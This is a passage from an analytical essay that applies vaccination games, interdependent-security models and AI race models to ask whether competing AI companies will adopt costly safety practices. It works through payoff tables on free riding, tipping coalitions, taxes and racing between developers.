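Tjikundi and Broom found that when people mix in networks instead of at random, coverage still falls as vaccination becomes more burdensome. If everyone has the same number of contacts, the formula keeps the same form. In the contact network of a Malawian village with 86 people, where contacts are unequal, self-interest produced more vaccination than in a network with equal contacts when r was below about 0.39, and less when r was higher. People in this model know the average risk but not their own, so the best-connected villagers are no more likely to get vaccinated than anyone else, although vaccinating them would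 protect the most people.

### What the shortfall costs

With these payoffs, some people get vaccinated at the equilibrium if r is below 1 − 1/R0. They lose r, and unvaccinated people face a risk of infection equal to r, so the average loss is r. At the threshold, a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population loses r and the rest lose nothing, so the average loss is r(1 − 1/R0). The average loss is therefore larger at the equilibrium by a fraction 1/(R0 − 1), for any r in this range. The table gives the results for r = 0.1.

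| R0 | Coverage at equilibrium | Herd immunity threshold | Share infected at equilibrium | Average cost at equilibrium | Average cost at threshold | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.4% | 50% | 5.6% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 5 | 77.8% | 80% | 2.2% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 25% |
| 10 | 88.9% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 11% |

Nobody gains from the free riding, because whenever refusing vaccination is an advantage, more people refuse until the advantage disappears. The unvaccinated therefore do no better than the vaccinated, whereas free riders in the threshold game do better than contributors.

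Voluntary vaccination can achieve most of the possible benefit even when the excess cost is 100%. For R0 = 2, the average cost without a vaccine would be 0.5. Voluntary vaccination lowers it to 0.1, achieving eight ninths of the best possible reduction. If the relative cost of vaccination were higher, at r = 0.4, voluntary vaccination would lower the average cost only to 0.4, while the best possible result would be 0.2. The excess would still be 100%, but people would miss two thirds of the possible benefit. Free riding therefore does more damage when a precaution costs more relative to the harm it prevents.

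Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal vaccine subsidies for endemic diseases*, derive the same infection risk for a perfect vaccine, and their social welfare formulas give the same excess cost. They also show that reaching the threshold is the best outcome if a vaccination costs less than an infection. Below the threshold, each extra vaccination prevents one infection on average, counting infections further along the chain of transmission. At the equilibrium, the vaccinated person receives only a share r of that benefit, so with r = 0.1, nine tenths of it goes to other people.

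A subsidy could bring a group to herd immunity, but it would have to be large. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues confirm Geoffard and Philipson's 1997 result that buyers will not eradicate a disease in the long run unless the vaccine is free to them. At the threshold an unvaccinated person faces no risk of infection, so even a small price is too much. If the vaccine also has side effects, making it free isn't enough, and somebody would have to pay people to take it.

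They find that free riding is greatest for moderately infectious diseases. A disease that barely spreads does little harm even without a vaccine, so the problem does not keep growing as R0 falls towards 1, although the table might suggest that it does. The average loss per person peaks at R0 = 1/(1 − r), where people are only just unwilling to get vaccinated. For r = 0.5, the peak is at R0 = 2. A very contagious disease frightens most people into getting vaccinated, and may even infect fewer people than a less contagious one, as the table's fourth column shows.

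Their companion paper on short epidemics, *Optimal Vaccine Subsidies for Epidemic Diseases* (2022), finds a similar peak. When a disease spreads very easily, one person's vaccination does little for others, who would probably catch it from somebody else. Most of the benefit goes to the person vaccinated, who has good reason to pay for it. The same might be true of AI companies. A company that thought an accident almost certain without testing would test for its own sake, while one that thought the danger moderate would be more tempted to rely on its rivals to test.

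The epidemic model also contains an exception to Bauch and Earn's result. If a vaccine arrives in the middle of an epidemic, people who already have the disease can still infect the last unvaccinated person, even when everybody else has been vaccinated. Everyone may therefore choose a perfect vaccine if its drawbacks are small enough and the disease is contagious enough.

Free riding can also affect which protections companies develop. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues consider a monopolist that can develop either a vaccine or an equally effective drug that treats patients without reducing transmission. The monopolist leans towards the drug, since nobody can benefit from the drug without buying it. AI companies may similarly prefer safety work that improves their own products over work that protects everyone.

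### Smallpox and Ebola

In 2003, the US government's plans for a bioterrorist attack with smallpox included compulsory vaccination for soldiers and perhaps voluntary vaccination for the public. Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003), in *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy*, asked how many people would volunteer if each cared only about staying alive. People could get vaccinated in advance or wait and seek the vaccine after an attack.

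They put the chance of an attack at 1%, the vaccine's risk of death at one in a million and the risk of death from smallpox at 30%. With these figures, waiting is safer if a person's chance of catching smallpox after an attack is below about 1 in 3,000. Only 19% of the population would get vaccinated in advance, although deaths would be lowest if 47% did. Leaving the choice to individuals would raise expected deaths by 54%.

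Since several of these figures were guesses, Bauch and colleagues repeated the calculation with 100,000 random combinations of plausible values. Self-interest never led to more vaccination than was best for the group. On average, it led to 48% coverage, compared with an optimum of 65%, and to 22% more deaths than at the optimum.

Polls at the time suggested that about 60% of Americans would take the vaccine, three times as many as the main calculation predicts. Bauch and colleagues suggest that people may have overestimated the danger, since their model also predicts 60% if the chance of an attack is set at 4.7%. Some people may have wanted to protect others, and it is easier to tell a pollster you would get vaccinated than to do it. The polls therefore don't refute the model, but they show how much its prediction depends on what people believe.

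When a disease is deadly enough, the shortfall almost disappears. *Ebola could be eradicated through voluntary vaccination* applies this kind of game to Ebola, which kills about half of the people who catch it. Coverage still stops below the threshold unless vaccination has no downsides, but the gap is tiny because those downsides are so small compared with the harm of infection.

Companies might be less cautious about an AI system that could cause a catastrophe than a person would be when deciding whether to get an Ebola vaccine. The person could die of the disease, but a company can lose no more than it is worth, however many people its product harms.

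### Few players and many

Shi and colleagues' threshold version of the vaccination game covers small groups as well as large populations. A group has N people, and herd immunity requires M of them. Vaccination costs r, as before. An unvaccinated person loses nothing if at least M people get vaccinated. If only n do, and n is less than M, that person catches the disease with probability

1 − N/(R0(N − n)).

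This is Bauch and Earn's formula with n/N as the coverage. Suppose that each person gets vaccinated with probability x, without knowing what the others will do. In equilibrium, the expected risk of staying unvaccinated equals the cost of vaccination:

Σ C(N − 1, n) × x^n × (1 − x)^(N − 1 − n) × [1 − N/(R0(N − n))] = r,

where the sum runs from n = 0 to n = M − 1. Each term multiplies the chance that exactly n of the others get vaccinated by the risk of infection in that case. Solving the equation for R0 = 2 and r = 0.1 gives these results:

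| People in the group | Vaccinations needed | Each person's chance of getting vaccinated | Group's chance of reaching the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 80% | 96% |
| 5 | 3 | 65% | 77% |
| 10 | 5 | 53% | 70% |
| Very many | Half | 44% | Almost zero |

Small groups do better because each person has a fair chance of affecting their own risk. Shi and colleagues also report that coverage falls as the group grows, although a sentence in their discussion states the opposite. They keep M fixed as N increases, so the disease also becomes less contagious. Coverage still falls in the table, where R0 is fixed.

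In simulations of networks with 1,000 to 10,000 people, where each person played only with immediate neighbours, the size of the whole network made no difference. When the cost of vaccination was low, people with fewer neighbours were more likely to get vaccinated. A large population in which each person has few neighbours can therefore behave more like a small group.

Small groups do better still if people can see who has already taken the vaccine. *Herd immunity and a vaccination game* (Lim and Zhang, 2020) describes an experiment for groups of eight. In one version, R0 is 2, the threshold is four vaccinations, vaccination costs 5 and infection costs 40. If three others are vaccinated, an unvaccinated person has a 20% chance of infection. That is an expected loss of 8, so it is worth paying 5 to be the fourth. A fifth person would avoid no further loss by vaccinating, so exactly four vaccinations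 is stable, as in the threshold game. The students who played this version could not see one another's decisions, and they reached four in most rounds but not all.

At the same prices, a larger group can stop short of herd immunity. When N/R0 is a whole number, the person whose vaccination would complete herd immunity faces a risk of R0/(N + R0) if they remain unvaccinated. For R0 = 2, that is 20% in a group of eight, 2.4% in a group of 80 and 0.025% in a group of 8,000. At a price of 5 and a loss of 40, vaccination is worth buying only if the risk is at least 12.5%. A group of 80 therefore stops at 35 vaccinations, five short of the 40 it needs.

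A group of eight can also fall short of herd immunity if infection is mild. In another version of the experiment, infection costs only 8, so the first vaccination saves its buyer only 4 and the fourth only 1.6, and neither is worth the price. Lim and Zhang's table predicts that nobody will get vaccinated in this version. This contradicts their statement that every version has equilibria in which exactly the threshold number get vaccinated, though the statement does hold for their other three main versions.

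The temptation to free ride also depends on the shape of the risk curve. In a version of the game where R0 is 4 and infection costs 16, the group needs six vaccinations. Once five people are vaccinated, the others still face a 33% risk of infection, so a sixth person would save 5.3 by getting vaccinated, just enough to make it worthwhile. If the risk fell in a straight line from 75% to zero, it would be 12.5% at that point, and the sixth person would save only 2. People are therefore less tempted to free ride when the risk stays high until the group is close to its threshold.

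Five AI companies are much closer in number to the group of eight than to a country's population. In a group of five with an R0 of 2, the third company to adopt would avoid a risk of about 17%, so adopting would be worthwhile if it cost less than a sixth of what the company stood to lose. A safety practice costing $100 million would be worthwhile for a company that could lose $1 billion in a disaster, but not for one that could lose $500 million, even if the public could lose $50 billion.

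AI accidents have no R0, so the 17% is only an illustration. But in any small group, one company's choice can noticeably change its own risk if the practice protects the company at all. A handful of developers might therefore reach a threshold that millions of parents would miss. If they failed, it would more likely be because the practice was expensive or because most of the harm would fall on other people. Their advantage would shrink if many more companies could build such systems.

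### Scares and slow recoveries

Coverage depends on what people believe about a vaccine, so it can fall even when the vaccine and the disease stay the same. Bauch and Earn found that vaccine scares tend to cause larger declines for more infectious diseases, such as measles and whooping cough. They also found that coverage is hard to restore afterwards, even once people are much less afraid of the vaccine.

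Their formula gives the first result only for severe scares. If parents come to believe that a vaccine is as bad as the disease, coverage falls towards zero whatever the value of R0, so it falls further if it started near 90% than if it started near 50%. Milder scares reduce coverage more when R0 is low. If r rises from 0.01 to 0.3, coverage falls by about 4 percentage points when R0 = 10 and by about 21 when R0 = 2.

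One reason coverage recovers slowly after a vaccine scare may be that parents gain less by returning to the vaccine than they expected to gain by refusing it. Take R0 = 2 and a scare that raises r from 0.01 to 1. When the scare begins, the risk of infection is 0.01, so parents expect to gain 0.99 by refusing. Suppose everyone refuses and r then returns to 0.01. The risk of infection is now 0.5, so a parent gains only 0.49 by going back, and the gain shrinks as others go back too. The formula also assumes that the disease has already returned to its new long-run level. In reality, a rare infection takes time to spread again, and refusing the vaccine seems safe until it does.

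Britain had a scare over the whooping cough vaccine in the 1970s. Bauch and colleagues describe a sustained drop in coverage, followed by relatively large outbreaks. They point out that vaccination makes a disease rare, so people come to see it as a small risk, and news about possible side effects can then push coverage below the critical level. *The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare*, a history by the vaccine alliance Gavi, concludes that parents who refused were wrong to think they were protecting their children, but it calls their worry reasonable, partly because the vaccine was unusually harsh.

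The scare is weaker evidence of free riding than it may seem, since Bradley and Navin's objection applies to parents who refused because they feared the vaccine. Free riders in the model refuse the vaccine because the disease is rare, and would accept it if the disease were common. Falling coverage alone doesn't show which reason parents had for refusing.

Recovery may also be easier in some cases than Bauch and Earn expected. Infection Control Today, a trade magazine, reported on a Harvard model of a flu-like disease in which small increases in the perceived drawbacks of vaccination led to much larger epidemics. The researchers said this sensitivity also makes it easy to get people vaccinating again after an outbreak. But when people in the model relied heavily on what their acquaintances did, vaccination could fall by as much as 14% and an epidemic could become four times as large.

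The two conclusions may apply to different kinds of disease. People decide about flu vaccines every year, and a bad winter soon changes their minds. Parents mostly decide about childhood vaccines once, and the disease may take years to return. In both cases, people return to vaccination only after an outbreak. If AI companies relaxed their precautions after several quiet years, an accident might lead them to restore the precautions, but only after the harm they were meant to prevent had occurred.

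### When safe AI makes people careless

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, found a cycle of this kind in a model of AI products, in which users become complacent first and developers then take advantage.

Developers make either a safe product, which costs more, or an unsafe one. They earn money whenever a user adopts their product. Users lose more from an unsafe product than they gain from a safe one. A user can adopt everything, adopt nothing, pay for reliable news about which products are safe, or follow free news that is no more accurate than a coin toss.

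In one example, a safe product costs its developer an extra 0.2, and each adoption earns the developer 0.4. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Reliable news costs the user 0.05 and is right 90% of the time. If all users follow it, a safe developer earns 0.16 on average and an unsafe one earns 0.04, so developers become safer.

With these payoffs, users do better to adopt every product without paying to check the news once more than about 88% of developers are safe. But if every user does that, a safe developer earns 0.2 and an unsafe one earns 0.4. If all the users who don't check adopt everything, developers prefer safety only while at least 62.5% of users check the news. Below that share, unsafe products spread until users lose enough to make checking worthwhile again.

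In this cycle, users free ride first, by skipping the news and relying on other users to keep developers honest. Unsafe developers then profit from the trust that safe ones have earned. As when vaccination makes a disease rare, safety removes the reason to be careful. Being unsafe can therefore become more profitable as the number of safe developers grows, even if their precautions do nothing to make other developers' products less dangerous.

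Whether the cycle continues depends on where it starts. In the example above, with the four kinds of user equally common, it continued when half of the developers started out safe. When only 45% did, the market collapsed until no developer made safe products and no user adopted any. With somewhat different costs, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6% of them ended in this collapse. In their simulations of smaller populations, where users and developers occasionally switched strategies at random, the populations consistently escaped the collapse and then cycled between safe and unsafe development.

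The model covers only harm to a product's own users, such as a patient who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot. Those users have a reason to check the next product, but people harmed by a system they never chose to use may not be customers who can refuse to buy it. Careful users would therefore not put the same pressure on developers to address the most serious dangers, which also threaten people who don't use the product.

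## The view that every developer's safety counts

In both the threshold game and the vaccination game, those who take a precaution also protect those who don't. Many AI safety practices don't seem to work this way. A company that tests its own model doesn't make its rivals' models safer, so if any one of the five companies could cause a disaster that harms everyone, all five need to test theirs. Some AI companies have taken this view of their own safeguards.

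Banks can fail this way. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, give the example of Barings, the oldest merchant bank in Britain until a single trader in its Singapore branch destroyed it. The other branches could not have saved the bank by being careful.

### Five companies and one disaster

Suppose that each company has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it skips the safety practice and a 1% chance if it adopts it. The figures are only illustrative, and the model treats the five risks as independent. With k adopters, the probability that none of the five systems causes a disaster is

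0.99^k × 0.8^(5 − k).

The table gives the chance that at least one does.

| Adopters | Chance of disaster | Reduction due to the latest adopter (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | – |
| 1 | 59% | 7.8 |
| 2 | 50% | 9.6 |
| 3 | 38% | 11.9 |
| 4 | 23% | 14.7 |
| 5 | 5% | 18.3 |

Three adopters provided the full benefit in the threshold game, but here they leave a 38% chance of disaster. Each adopter also lowers that chance by more than the one before. When the first company adopts, it removes nearly all of its own risk, but there is still a 59% chance that one of the other four will cause a disaster. When the fifth company decides, the other four are very probably safe, so its own system is the main danger left. Near the vaccination threshold, by contrast, each further vaccination does less for the person who gets it.

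The last company to hold out therefore differs from the usual free rider. A person who skips a vaccine in a well-protected population adds little to anybody's risk, but this company keeps the chance of disaster at 23% when it could be 5%. The other four can object to that danger without having to argue that the company is treating them unfairly.

The last adopter reduces the chance of disaster more than the first, by an amount that depends on the size of the risks. If an unsafe system were certain to cause a disaster, adoption would achieve nothing until all five companies had adopted, which is Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule. If the risks were a tenth as large (2% without adoption and 0.1% with it), the first adopter would lower the chance of disaster by 1.75 percentage points and the last by 1.89. This is close to the sum rule, under which each company's contribution doesn't depend on how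 many others have adopted. Three adopters would then achieve nearly three fifths of the possible reduction, but the two holdouts would leave a 4.2% chance of disaster instead of 0.5%. That difference could be intolerable if the disaster were bad enough.

### Why nobody wants to go first

Suppose now that every company would lose the same amount in a disaster, whoever caused it, and that adopting the practice costs 0.11 of that loss. The last column of the table also shows what a company gains by adopting, since adopting lowers its own chance of suffering a disaster along with everyone else's. The first company to adopt would gain 0.078 of the loss and the second 0.096, both less than the cost. Once two companies have adopted, a third gains 0.119 and has a reason to join them. The fourth gains 0.147 and the fifth 0.183.

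The game has two Nash equilibria, one with no adopters and one with five. Its tipping point is two adopters, but this is not a provision threshold, because the chance of disaster with two adopters is still 50%. The first two adopters also take a risk, because if no third company followed, adoption would cost each of them 0.11 and bring a benefit of only 0.096, so each would do better to stop.

If all five companies adopted the practice, each would expect to lose about 0.16 (0.11 for the practice and 0.05 for the remaining risk), compared with 0.67 if none did. A company that skips the practice when the other four have adopted it saves 0.11 but adds 0.183 to its own expected loss, so free riding is tempting only while adoption is low.

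As in the vaccination game, this depends on how much the company could lose. For a company that stood to lose half as much, adopting would cost 0.22 of its loss, and it would not adopt even if the other four had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which may leave companies with too little incentive to prevent them.

Adoption would also be harder to start with more companies. With 20 companies and the same risks, a lone adopter would gain only 0.003 of what it would lose in a disaster, because one of the other 19 would almost certainly cause one anyway. At a cost of 0.11, 18 companies would have to adopt the practice before the last two wanted to. Even if all 20 adopted it, the chance of disaster would be 18%, so the number of companies building such systems could matter as well as the share that adopt the practice.

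### Bombs in other airlines' luggage

The five companies' problem resembles one that Kunreuther and Heal (2002) described in *Interdependent Security* after the attacks of September 2001. They use "interdependent security" to mean situations in which each party's risk depends on the precautions others take. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to pay for a system that screens luggage for bombs.

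The simplest version has two airlines. Without screening, an airline has a probability p of an explosion from a bag it checked in itself. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a probability q that a bomb arrives in a bag transferred from that airline. An explosion costs L, and a second one would add no damage. Screening costs c and finds every bomb in the bags an airline checks in, but the airline doesn't screen transferred bags.

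If the other airline screens, an airline can remove its only remaining danger by screening too, so it will pay up to pL. If the other airline doesn't screen, a transferred bomb may destroy the plane anyway. Screening then makes a difference only if no such bomb arrives, which has a probability of 1 − q, so the airline will pay only up to

p(1 − q)L.

Kunreuther and Heal use the values p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = 1,000 and c = 95. Screening is worth 100 to an airline if the other airline screens and 80 if the other doesn't, so either both airlines pay the 95 or neither does. If neither pays, each expects to lose 280, nearly three times the cost of screening.

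According to Heal and Kunreuther's *Interdependent Security* (2004), the terrorists who bombed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 checked in a bag in Malta with an airline that had minimal security. The transferred bag passed through Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected it because staff assumed somebody had done so in Malta.

Danger spreads between airlines much as infection spreads between people, but the incentives to take precautions are opposite. A perfect vaccine protects a person against infection from any source, so it becomes less useful as other people get vaccinated. Screening protects an airline only against bombs in the bags it checks in. When other airlines screen too, they remove a danger it couldn't control, which makes its own screening more useful. Heal and Kunreuther mention one exception, the Israeli airline El Al, whose precautions worked more like a vaccine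 because it also screened bags transferred from other airlines.

A bomb destroys one plane, but a virus that enters a network through one computer can damage all the others. Kunreuther and Heal show that this difference matters most in large groups. If an airline exchanges bags with many others and none of them screens, screening is still worth at least about 37% of what it would be worth if they all did. In a very large network where no other computer is protected, protecting one is worth almost nothing. The five AI companies are like the network because one company's failure harms them all, which is why a lone adopter gains so little when there are 20 developers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies interdependent security to AI agents in finance, where one poorly protected agent also raises the risk to its neighbours, and agents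 that decide separately invest too little in protection.

### Which companies to persuade first

If each company's incentive to invest rises as others invest, persuading a few companies may be enough to bring in the rest. Heal and Kunreuther define a "minimum critical coalition" as the smallest group whose investment makes everyone else want to invest too. Among the five identical developers, any two form such a group. When companies differ, the group consists of those that impose the largest expected losses on others, provided that each company's risk falls evenly on the others and that the ranking doesn't change as others invest.

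Heal and Kunreuther illustrate this with three airlines. Screening would cost the first two 85 each and the third 200, and the third is the most likely to pass on a bomb. If no other airline screens, screening is worth only 63 to each of the first two. Once the third airline screens, it is worth 90 to each of them, and both follow. Each one's losses fall from an expected 433 to 85, so the two could afford to pay the third airline to screen first.

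The smallest coalition is not always the cheapest to persuade, although they conclude that it is. Their proof shows only that the cheapest coalition has no unnecessary members, and a group of two may have none even though a different company could bring in the rest by itself. If the costs in their example were 75 for each of the first two airlines and 199 for the third, the third could still bring in the others by itself, but it would need a payment of 37, because screening is worth only 162 to it while nobody else screens. Paying the first two airlines 12 each would bring in the third for a total of 24. If the AI company with the most dangerous systems is also the most reluctant, it may be cheaper to start with its rivals.

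Developers may also adopt the practice in a chain, with each adoption making the next worthwhile. If the practice costs the five developers 0.07, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14 and 0.18 of their loss, the first adopts alone because adoption is worth 0.078 to it, more than its cost. Adoption is then worth 0.096 to the second, which also adopts, and so on until all five have adopted. If the first developer's cost were 0.08, nobody would start, even with the other four costs unchanged.

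*Supermodularity and Tipping* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2006) proves that a tipping group exists whenever each player's incentive to act rises as others act, and everyone acting and no one acting are both equilibria. The group can be large. In the earlier example, it includes 18 of the 20 developers.

A government could also tax companies that don't invest, as Kunreuther and Heal suggest. For the five identical developers, a tax of slightly more than 0.032 of the loss would make adoption worthwhile even for a developer that expected to adopt alone. Once all five had adopted, none would pay the tax, and all would have reason to continue even if the government abolished it, whereas a vaccination subsidy would have to stay in place.

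### Vaccines that only partly work

Vaccination can work like airline security if the vaccine is imperfect. A vaccinated person is still partly exposed to infection from others, just as an airline that screens its own bags is still exposed to bags transferred from other airlines. *The Vaccination Game* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2005) showed that this can turn vaccination from a strategic substitute into a strategic complement, with a tipping point.

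Augsburger, Galanthay and colleagues (2023), in *Imperfect vaccine can yield multiple Nash equilibria in vaccination games*, worked out when this happens. They extended Bauch and Earn's model to a vaccine that reduces the rate of infection by a fraction e. Let x be the rate at which an unvaccinated person catches the disease, divided by the death rate. The lifetime risk of infection is then

x/(1 + x) without the vaccine, and

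(1 − e)x/(1 + (1 − e)x) with it.

The benefit of the vaccine is how much it lowers a person's chance of catching the disease. This benefit is small when the disease is rare, because few people would catch it anyway, and when it is very common, because many vaccinated people are exposed so often that they eventually catch it. The benefit is largest between these extremes. If a disease is very common, each vaccination can therefore make the vaccine more useful to the next person by reducing their exposure.

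If a disease has an R0 of 5, the vaccine has e = 0.85, and infection is 2.3 times as bad as vaccination, people will get vaccinated when it lowers their lifetime risk of infection by at least 43.5 percentage points. When nobody else is vaccinated, the vaccine lowers the risk from 80% to 37.5%, which is not quite enough. At 21% coverage it lowers the risk from 77.3% to 33.9%, which is just enough. Above that tipping point, coverage keeps rising until it reaches 62%, where the benefit has fallen back to 43.5 points. Herd immunity would require 94%. The population therefore needs a push to start vaccinating, and free riding then keeps coverage below the herd immunity threshold.

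A weaker vaccine can produce the same all-or-nothing choice the airlines face. If e is 0.7 and infection is 3.6 times as bad as vaccination, coverage falls to zero if it starts below about 58% and rises to 100% if it starts above that level. Even full coverage would not eliminate the disease.

These results hold only under fairly special conditions. In the first example, there is a tipping point only if infection is between about 2.26 and 2.35 times as bad as vaccination, and the ratio would be far higher for a dangerous disease and a safe vaccine. Augsburger and colleagues also found that if R0 is below about 2.62, a vaccine good enough to eliminate the disease never produces more than one equilibrium. Bauch and Earn's account therefore still fits many familiar vaccines, but the difference between vaccination and airline security is a matter of degree. An AI company whose safety practice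 gave it some protection from its rivals' systems could fall anywhere between the two.

### Harms that add up and flaws that everyone shares

The argument that all five companies need to adopt the safety practice is strongest for a single disaster that any of them could cause. Many harms from AI are smaller and more frequent, such as bad medical advice, and their total may depend on how many people use each system. Suppose the five companies have 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the market, and the practice prevents 95% of the harm from an adopter's system. If the three largest adopt it, total harm falls by 81%, compared with 95% if all five do.

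In that case each company's contribution depends on its market share, not on how many others have adopted the practice. Heal and Kunreuther show that a tipping coalition can't exist if damages simply add up, so the three largest companies would protect their own users without giving the other two a new reason to adopt. It might still be tolerable for those two not to adopt if the practice would cost them more than the harm it prevented. This is also an argument for exempting small developers by law.

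A developer's market share is a poor guide to the harm its system may cause when people who intend harm can choose which system to use. Heal and Kunreuther observe that terrorists are likely to pick airlines with weak security, as burglars pick houses without alarms. Similarly, an AI company with 5% of the market may account for far more than 5% of the harm if fraudsters turn to it after four other companies refuse them. In Heal and Kunreuther's model, airlines that haven't invested in security become likelier targets as others invest, which encourages them to invest too. An AI company has less reason to react this way when the fraudster's victims are not its customers.

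The risks may also not be independent. Suppose all five systems contain the same flaw, which has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and an adopter can fix it only in its own system. With no adopters, the chance of disaster is 20%, much lower than the 67% in the first model, but it stays at 20% until the fifth company adopts, when it falls to 1%. At a cost of 0.11, a company would adopt only if it expected all the others to do so.

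If the flaw is in a model that all five buy from one supplier, however, the supplier could fix it for everybody. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a supply chain in which several competing firms build on one provider's language model. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest less than the profit-maximising amount, because it isn't fully paid for the benefits of its safety work. If the provider left a serious flaw in the shared model, the number of careful firms would be a poor measure of the danger.

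The tipping point also depends on the assumption that a disaster costs all five companies the same. If each company paid only for disasters that its own system caused, it would gain 0.19 of the loss by adopting, whatever the others did. At a cost of 0.11, all five would adopt without coordination. Legal liability could bring companies closer to that position, but Kunreuther and Heal knew of no case of a court holding one party liable to another for failing to invest in protection. They added that after an explosion it would be hard to establish which airline had accepted the bag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about AI companies, which have less incentive to invest in safety if harms are hard to trace to their source.

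## The view that competition, not free riding, is the main problem

A company that had to pay for every disaster it caused might still skip the safety practice if testing let a competitor release first. In the last section's example, adopting the practice gained such a company 0.19 and cost it 0.11, both measured as fractions of the loss from a disaster, for a net gain of 0.08. If the months spent on testing also lost it customers worth more than that, it would do better to skip the practice.

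Vaccination games leave out competition, because an unvaccinated person doesn't overtake the people who got vaccinated. An AI company that skips six months of testing may overtake its rivals, and this would give it a reason to skip the testing even if nobody else's precautions protected it. A free rider can compensate the others by paying a share of their testing costs, but they would still have lost six months.

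### A race between two developers

*To regulate or not* models two teams racing for a large prize B, such as control of a market. A team that works safely needs W rounds to finish. In each round, safe work costs c and moves the team at speed 1, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed, s. The teams also share an income b each round from products sold along the way, in proportion to their speeds. The table gives a team's payoff for one round, using the simplified form from *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

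| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Team works safely | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Team works unsafely | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

A team that always works unsafely also has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned in the race. Suppose the prize is 10,000 and safe work takes 100 rounds. Two safe teams finish together and share the prize, which comes to 50 a round each. An unsafe team needs only 67 rounds, so winning alone is worth 150 a round to it. Adding the income from each round gives these averages:

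| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Team always unsafe | 152.4 × (1 − p) | 77 × (1 − p) |

If p is 50%, two safe teams earn 51 each and two unsafe teams earn 38.5 each, so both would be better off if both were safe. But a team with a safe rival can earn 76 by working unsafely, and a team with an unsafe rival earns 38.5 by working unsafely and only 0.6 by being careful. The team with an unsafe rival has nobody else's safety to rely on, and skips safety because it would lose the prize if it were careful.

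The prize is so large here that the income from single rounds hardly matters. Two safe teams then do better than two unsafe ones when s(1 − p) is below 1, which means p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33%. To see which behaviour would spread, *To regulate or not* models a population of teams that tend to copy whoever earns more. Safe work usually spreads if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the teams would all be better off working safely, but unsafe work usually spreads. Outside that range, the behaviour that is better for the teams (unsafe work below 33%, safe work above 78%) is also the one that usually spreads.

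When both teams are safe, neither gains by switching to unsafe work once the risk exceeds a lower threshold, 1 − 1/(2s), or 67%. But two unsafe teams have no reason to switch above that threshold either. Even at a risk of 90%, a team with an unsafe rival earns 7.7 by working unsafely and 0.6 by working safely. A team's better choice therefore depends on how sure it is that its rival will be safe. At a risk of 70%, safety is better only if the team is at least 81% sure, and at 78%, being 50% sure is enough.

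With five teams instead of two, the range in which safety is best for everyone but still loses out runs from 33% to 94%. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and one such team is enough to beat all the safe teams to the prize.

"Best for all" means best for the teams, since the model includes nobody else. Suppose a disaster also does the public harm worth nine times the prize. Safety is then best overall once p is above 3.3%, although the teams' incentives haven't changed. The model's conclusion that unsafe work should be left alone when the risk is below 33% therefore suits projects that can fail without hurting outsiders.

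The limits stay the same if a disaster strikes both teams instead of only the unsafe one, because a safe team that is losing a short race has earned almost nothing that the disaster could destroy. But a real company in that position might have an existing business to lose, which would give it a reason to want the race slowed.

In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and teams may even be more careful than is good for them. With the same figures, two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones until the risk reaches 50%. But teams that start safely and then copy their rival's last move tend to replace the unsafe ones when the risk is above 25%. Copying doesn't help in a short race, because an unsafe team that gets ahead in the first round stays ahead and wins the prize.

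Safe teams can also act against unsafe ones, for instance by reporting them or refusing to work with them, though this slows down the safe teams too. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) argue that punishing all unsafe work would also discourage risks worth taking. They propose a pledge that takes effect only if both teams sign it, with penalties only for a signatory that breaks it. In their model, this produces more safety than punishment alone when the risk is between 33% and 78%. But the pledge allows another kind of free riding, because a team can sign and keep it while leaving others with the burden of punishing cheats. Teams have no such burden to avoid if an outside institution imposes the penalties.

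### When two firms would pause together

Companies that already earn money from AI have something to lose even when they are behind. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* whether this could lead two profit-seeking firms to slow down without a government forcing them to, as several heads of AI companies had publicly proposed.

In their model, each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any moment. Safety, which includes both research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety. It can then strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. Neither firm pays for safety or can speed it up, so neither can free ride on the other's safety work, and the only temptation is to develop faster.

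A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's rises. In the simplest version, the disaster has a constant rate λ whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. Two firms that start level, at the edge of what is safe, then face one of three situations:

| Rate of disaster λ | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
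| Between the two limits | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety, but not racing at all times |

If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − g, and each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the danger is smaller than that gain, racing is worthwhile even if the rival also races. A firm whose rival will race regardless compares the danger with (1 − g)α, because slowing down would reduce its own growth without slowing the rival. The two limits differ by (1 − g)β because each firm's progress hurts the other, and they would be the same if the firms served separate markets and β were zero.

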